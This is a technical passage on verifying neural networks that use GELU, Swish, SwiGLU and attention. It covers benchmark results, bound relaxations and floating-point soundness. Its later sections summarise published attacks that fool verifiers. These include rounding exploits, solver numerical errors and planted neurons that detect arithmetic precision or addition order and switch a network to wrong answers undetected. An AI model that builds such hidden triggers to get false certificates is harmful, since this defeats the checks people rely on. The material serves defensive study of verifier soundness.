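*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), scheduled for 24 and 25 July in Lisbon, still includes the ViT benchmark from 2023, so this part of the competition adds no newer transformers.

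Its ViT results also need careful reading. On instance 39, two tools took 26.6 and 54.2 seconds to report that the property holds, while a third took 1.11 seconds. On instances 52, 54 and 56 to 58, the fast tool answered in about a second and no other tool gave an answer. This could be a real advance in speed, but the benchmark cannot confirm it because its creators removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples. They warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers.

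The 2025 rules would not catch such an error either, because they accepted a claim that a property holds unless another tool produced a valid counterexample. One entrant that year, SobolBox, searched for violations by sampling and could report that a property holds without proving it. Such a program could do well on ViT simply because counterexamples are hard to find.

### How large are the transformers that tools can verify?

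The two networks in the ViT benchmark have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, while the smallest model in the original Vision Transformer paper has about 86 million. One benchmark network has two layers and the other has three, with three attention heads per layer. The two networks classify about 60 and 62 per cent of unperturbed CIFAR images correctly.

The α,β-CROWN team made the networks this small because transformers are difficult to verify. It also replaced layer normalisation, the usual way to rescale values inside a transformer, with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the input. Batch normalisation uses fixed numbers after training, which makes it an affine map. Even with these changes, the benchmark limits perturbations to 1/255 per pixel and each tool to 100 seconds per image.

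cGAN contains much larger networks, with 500,000 to 68 million parameters, though this range also includes networks without transformers. Verifying them is easier in one respect, because only five inputs vary. A tool can split the ranges of five inputs much more thoroughly than those of the 3,072 inputs in a CIFAR image.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty in general. The competition also includes VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to vary.

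The largest GELU networks in these tests are Kern and colleagues' CIFAR network and the ResNet that GenBaB handled. Both are convolutional, so neither result shows that a tool can verify a transformer with GELU.

### Attention

Attention would make transformers hard to verify even if their activations were linear. In a Vision Transformer, each attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every image patch. It multiplies the queries and keys to get a score for each pair of patches, and a softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then multiplies the values by these weights and adds up the results. Both multiplications involve two quantities that depend on the input, so neither is an affine map.

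A product of two such quantities needs its own relaxation. If p ranges over an interval of width w and q over one of width v, the tightest convex relaxation of pq has a gap of w·v/2 between its upper and lower bounds at the centre of the box. A score is the sum of many such products, and the gaps can add up.

The number of scores also grows quickly as patches get smaller. Splitting a 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR image into 16 by 16 patches gives 4 patches and 16 pairs per head, while 8 by 8 patches give 16 patches and 256 pairs. The two networks in the ViT benchmark use these two patch sizes.

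If the benchmark does use ReLU, its difficulty cannot come from the dip in GELU. But the results do not measure how much difficulty GELU would add. Measuring this would require transformers that differ only in their activation, trained the same way and tested on the same images. The convolutional networks above cannot provide this comparison because they contain no attention.

### SwiGLU

Many language models, including LLaMA, don't apply Swish on its own. They use SwiGLU, which multiplies the output of a Swish neuron by a second weighted sum:

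SwiGLU output = SiLU(a)·b

Here a and b are different weighted sums of the same inputs. A verifier that bounds SiLU perfectly still has to bound the product.

Suppose a and b both lie in [−2, 2]. The adaptive rule puts SiLU(a) in [−0.279, 1.762], an interval of width 2.04. The interval for b has width 4, so the product rule leaves a gap of 2.04 × 4/2 = 4.08 at the centre of the box, even if the verifier has the exact value of SiLU there.

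Suppose instead that the verifier handles the product exactly but encloses SiLU between its two best lines, x/2 and the chord, which are 0.762 apart. Multiplying by b, whose absolute value is at most 2, gives a gap of at most 1.52. In this example, the product therefore causes much more error than the activation.

For narrow intervals of equal width around a = 0, the gap from the product is 4/|b| times the gap from the activation, so the product contributes the larger gap when |b| is less than 4.

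A verifier that also decomposes SiLU has to relax two products in a row. With a and b in [−2, 2], relaxing the first product gives SiLU(a) a lower bound of −1.762, although its true minimum is −0.279. This widens the interval for SiLU(a) from 2.04 to 3.52 and increases the gap from the second product from 4.08 to 7.05. A dedicated relaxation for Swish would avoid this increase, but the gap of 4.08, which is the larger part of the error, would remain.

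GenBaB can split the intervals of products as well as activations. Halving the intervals of both a and b reduces the product's gap to about a quarter of its size, but it creates four subproblems for a single SwiGLU neuron. A layer in a typical language model has thousands of these neurons, so splitting can tighten only a small fraction of them.

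## Does the proof hold for the network that actually runs?

The proof does not automatically hold for the network that runs. A verifier proves a statement about a formula in exact arithmetic, but the running network may use a different formula, and it rounds almost every result. For GELU, a small fixed margin covers the change of formula. Rounding errors across a whole network are harder to cover, and researchers have exploited them to get false certificates from several verifiers.

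### The tanh formula

Many programs compute GELU with the tanh approximation that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed:

g(x) = 0.5x(1 + tanh[√(2/π)(x + 0.044715x³)])

The tanh approximation of GELU has a minimum of about −0.17004, at x ≈ −0.7524, while the minimum of exact GELU is about −0.16997. The property GELU(x) + 0.17 > 0 therefore holds for exact GELU but not for the approximation. A verifier that uses exact GELU can correctly certify the property, but the certificate is wrong for a network that runs the tanh formula.

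The difference g(x) − GELU(x) is the same at x and −x, because both functions are x/2 plus an even part. Evaluating it numerically shows that g is at most 0.00048 above exact GELU, near x = ±2.70, and at most 0.00024 below it, near x = ±1.36. So if L and U are sound bounds for exact GELU on some interval, then on the same interval

L − 0.00024 ≤ g(x) ≤ U + 0.00048

Bounding lines can be shifted by the same amounts. Swapping the two margins turns bounds for the tanh formula into bounds for exact GELU. A verifier should confirm these margins with interval arithmetic before using them.

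The upper line for GELU on [−3, 2] from the convex hull example, 0.392x + 1.172, shows why the margin matters. At x = −3, the line has height −0.00400. Exact GELU is −0.00405, just below the line, but the tanh formula gives −0.00364, above it. Raising the constant to 1.17248 makes the line sound for both.

Paulsen and Wang's LinSyn bounds the tanh formula for GELU, while Kern and colleagues bound x·Φ(x), even though both test the same networks. LinSyn's safety margin, about 0.0000012, is some 400 times too small to cover the difference between the two formulas, but the mismatch probably changes few verdicts.

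### HardSwish needs its own bounds

HardSwish, the piecewise approximation to Swish, is 0 up to x = −3, x(x + 3)/6 between −3 and 3, and x above 3. Its minimum is −0.375, at x = −1.5, compared with −0.2785 for the SiLU. A verifier that used the SiLU's minimum as the lower bound for HardSwish would set it almost 0.1 too high.

In principle, adding a margin to the SiLU bounds could make them cover HardSwish, but the margin would have to be large. HardSwish is up to 0.106 below SiLU and up to 0.143 above it, and the larger gap is about 300 times the largest difference between the two versions of GELU. Treating HardSwish as a separate function gives much tighter bounds.

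Its convex hull is also easier to compute. The middle piece is a parabola, and the corners at −3 and 3 play the role of the inflection points. If l ≤ −3 and u ≥ 3, the tangent condition is a quadratic equation, so the tie points have a closed form:

t₁ = l + √(l² + 3l),  t₂ = u − √(u² − 3u)

On [−4, 4], the lower envelope of hard-swish is a line of slope −1/6 from −4 to −2, the function's own parabola from −2 to 2, and a line of slope 7/6 from 2 to 4. The upper envelope is the chord, x/2 + 2.

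### Which rounding errors are safe?

HardSwish's minimum, −0.375, has an exact binary representation. For GELU and SiLU, a program can only store an approximation of the minimum, and it must round down to keep the lower bound sound. SiLU's minimum is about −0.27846. Rounding to the nearest four decimals gives −0.2785, which happens to be sound, but rounding to three gives −0.278, which is too high.

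Storing the minimiser and evaluating the function there is also slightly unsafe, because any error in the minimiser gives a value above the true minimum. At −0.75, for instance, GELU is about −0.1699705, which is 0.0000007 too high. The error is small because the curve is almost flat near its minimum.

Convexity gives the program a guaranteed lower bound on GELU without the exact minimiser. GELU's slope is less than 0.00078 at −0.75 and already negative at −0.76, so the minimum lies between these two points. The curve stays on or above its tangent at −0.75, which drops by less than 0.0000078 between −0.75 and −0.76. GELU is therefore never below −0.16998.

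Errors in a tie point matter much more. On [−3, 2], GELU's left tie point is about −0.9762. If a program rounds it to −0.98, the contact point falls slightly outside the safe range. The tangent there is −0.00205 at x = −3, where GELU is −0.00405, so the intended lower bound is 0.002 too high. It stays above the curve until about x = −2.97, which is less than 1 per cent of the interval, so a test with a few random points would probably miss the error. Rounding to −0.97 instead gives a tangent that passes 0.0033 below the left end of the graph, which is sound and only slightly looser.

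A program can also repair the line afterwards. A tangent to the convex part only has to be checked at l and u, so the program can compare the line with the graph at those points and lower it by the larger violation, plus a small allowance for rounding in the comparison.

When the interval contains zero, neither rounding direction is safe for the slope, because rounding it down lowers the line for positive x but raises it for negative x. The program should fix the rounded slope first and then choose the constant that makes the line a valid bound.

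### Computing erf, exp and the sums

Even with the right formula, a computer only approximates erf and exp. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the results of C's standard maths functions depend on the implementation. Two computers can therefore get slightly different outputs from the same GELU network.

Rounding can also break properties that proofs rely on. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating point (float32), it falls from 0.9375 at 15 to 0.93749994 at about 15.000003. The adaptive interval rule assumes that GELU never decreases to the right of its minimum, so a computed value could fall outside the interval by a similar amount.

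For GELU, the textbook formula 0.5x(1 + erf(x/√2)) loses accuracy at large negative inputs. At x = −6, erf is so close to −1 that float32 rounds it to exactly −1, and the formula returns 0 instead of about −0.000000006. A proof that GELU(x) < 0 on [−7, −6] is therefore correct in exact arithmetic but does not hold for the formula computed in float32.

Such errors are tiny for a single neuron but can accumulate when a layer adds many terms. A classical result bounds the rounding error of a sum of n terms by (n − 1)·u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is about 0.00000006 for float32. The table compares the possible errors for a weighted sum of 1,000 GELU neurons, with weights of size 0.1 and outputs no larger than 1.

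| Source of error | Largest possible error in the sum |
|---|---|
| Endpoint rule misses the dip | 17 |
| Bounds are for exact GELU, but the network uses the tanh formula | 0.048 |
| Minimum stored as −0.1699 | 0.007 |
| Float32 rounding while adding the terms | 0.006 |

These are worst cases, and rounding errors usually largely cancel. But later layers can amplify the errors, and someone who controls the weights can make them much larger.

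### How rounding has defeated verifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then used the verifier to find the allowed image closest to being misclassified. They made tiny random changes to that image to try to make the real network give the wrong answer. The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, using 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR images on five implementations of the same network. The Winograd method, which computes convolutions quickly but with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the successes.

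False certificates were harder to get from CROWN because its bounds are loose. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard had to build a special network to get a false certificate from it. Verifiers that use linear relaxations for GELU or Swish should have similar accidental protection on ordinary networks, but it is not guaranteed.

In 2021, Zombori and colleagues published an attack that exploits numerical errors in the optimisation solvers inside some verifiers. *No Soundness in the Real World* repeated the attack in 2025. MIPVerify and two other solver-based verifiers still failed, while the verifiers that use only bound propagation detected the problem.

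The 2025 paper also introduced attacks that fooled bound propagation. The researchers planted neurons in an MNIST network that detect how the computer does its arithmetic. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in float32 but 1 in float64, and a neuron can use this difference to switch the network to wrong answers. The network classifies 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in one mode and 0.11 per cent in the other. Another planted neuron responds to the order of additions. With the same graphics processor and software, that network's accuracy was 0.11 per cent when it received images one at a time and 98.11 per cent in batches of ten.

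All ten verifier configurations tested missed the planted behaviour in at least two networks. One of these two never misbehaved in the eight environments the researchers tried, but the other, which reacts to precision, misbehaved in at least one.

Exact arithmetic inside the verifier does not solve the problem either. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that calculates with exact fractions. On ordinary MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR networks, his search found false certificates only for tiny perturbations, between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, and none at the usual sizes.

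Murray then added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in float32, cancelling such large numbers leaves rounding errors. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but 24 of these certificates were false. The same change produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR.

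These experiments used ReLU networks, but the rounding errors arise in the weighted sums, which GELU and Swish networks compute in the same way. Rounding seems unlikely to matter at normal perturbation sizes if someone trained the network in good faith, but a certificate that ignores it gives little assurance about a network from an untrusted source.

The leading tools still have this gap. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations. *No Soundness in the Real World* is more favourable to the CROWN family, describing its bounds as correct for the network in exact arithmetic, but it agrees that they don't cover the network that actually runs.

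### Outward rounding

The standard remedy is outward rounding, where the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. According to Murray, PyRAT protects its own calculations this way. The method works for any activation, including GELU and Swish, as long as the verifier also has guaranteed bounds for erf and exp.

Outward rounding covers the running network only if the verifier adds the terms in the same order and with the same precision as the network. Take the sum 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 in float64. Every step is exact when computed from left to right, so interval arithmetic returns [1, 1]. A network that instead computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gets 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. *No Soundness in the Real World* suggests that finding the worst order is NP-hard in general.

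A verifier can avoid this search by using the classical error bound described above, which holds for every order of addition at a given precision. The bound is sound but looser, and it can be useless for networks with huge weights that cancel. Murray's own certifier uses this kind of error analysis.

In his float64 experiments, accounting for rounding lost no certificates, either in his certifier or in GPUPoly, a verifier from the ERAN toolset. In float32, his certifier's verified accuracy on MNIST fell only from 95.40 to 95.17 per cent. On CIFAR it fell from 35.95 to 16.96 per cent, or to 27.52 per cent with extra measurements of the network before deployment. The verified accuracy of GPUPoly's float32 version on CIFAR fell from 41.26 to 0.02 per cent. Running the network in float64 may therefore be the simplest option when a certificate matters.

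Jia and Rinard suggest quantisation as an alternative. If all activations are multiples of one fixed step and all weights are multiples of another, and the product of the two steps is more than twice the largest rounding error, then rounding each result to the nearest multiple of that product removes the error. In such a network, GELU with 8-bit inputs is a table of 256 values, from which a verifier can read exact bounds.

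### Guaranteed values for erf and exp

A maths library is correctly rounded if it always returns the floating-point number nearest to the exact result. Manino and colleagues describe one such library, CORE-MATH, whose algorithms have formal proofs. If a network uses correctly rounded functions, each call has a known maximum error, which the verifier can add to its bounds for GELU or Swish.

With other libraries, one can test every input, because an activation takes only one input and float32 has about 4.3 billion values. Manino and colleagues used exhaustive checks to establish which properties of common activations still hold after rounding. The same approach could measure a particular GELU routine's largest deviation from the exact function, which would be a proven margin for the verifier's lines.

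This does not scale to whole networks. Manino and colleagues ran eight general software verifiers, which analyse the actual C code, on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small programs with known answers. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11 per cent of the programs and wrong ones on 3 per cent. The set includes six properties of GELU in its erf form and six of the gate x·σ(y), which is Swish when x = y.

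### Testing for false proofs

SoundnessBench, the set of networks with hidden counterexamples, still covers neither GELU nor Swish. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the 2026 edition added a residual network but kept ReLU as the only activation.

The one-neuron test from earlier can fill part of this gap. Let x lie in [−2, 1] and ask the tool to prove three properties:

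- GELU(x) + 0.1699 > 0 is false for both versions of GELU, so a tool that verifies it is unsound.
- GELU(x) + 0.17 > 0 is true for the exact function and false for the tanh formula. A sound tool that verifies it must be using the exact function.
- GELU(x) + 0.1701 > 0 is true for both, so a failure here only shows that the bounds are loose.

### Machine-checked proofs

Murray formalised his theory in Rocq, a program that checks every logical step of a proof. Such checking is the strongest protection against mistakes in a derivation. His theorems require an activation that introduces no rounding of its own, such as ReLU, absolute value or hard tanh. This excludes GELU and Swish, and also HardSwish, whose formula involves a multiplication and a division. Murray expects that each activation that rounds would add one more term to the error bound. A separate Python program, which has no formal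 proof, issues his certificates.

The solver checks in LinSyn and example-guided synthesis cover GELU and Swish, but only in exact arithmetic. They do not cover rounding errors that arise when the verifier later propagates the linear bounds through the network.

The adaptive interval rule and the chord as an upper line would be good candidates for formal proofs, because each depends on one simple fact about the activation's shape.
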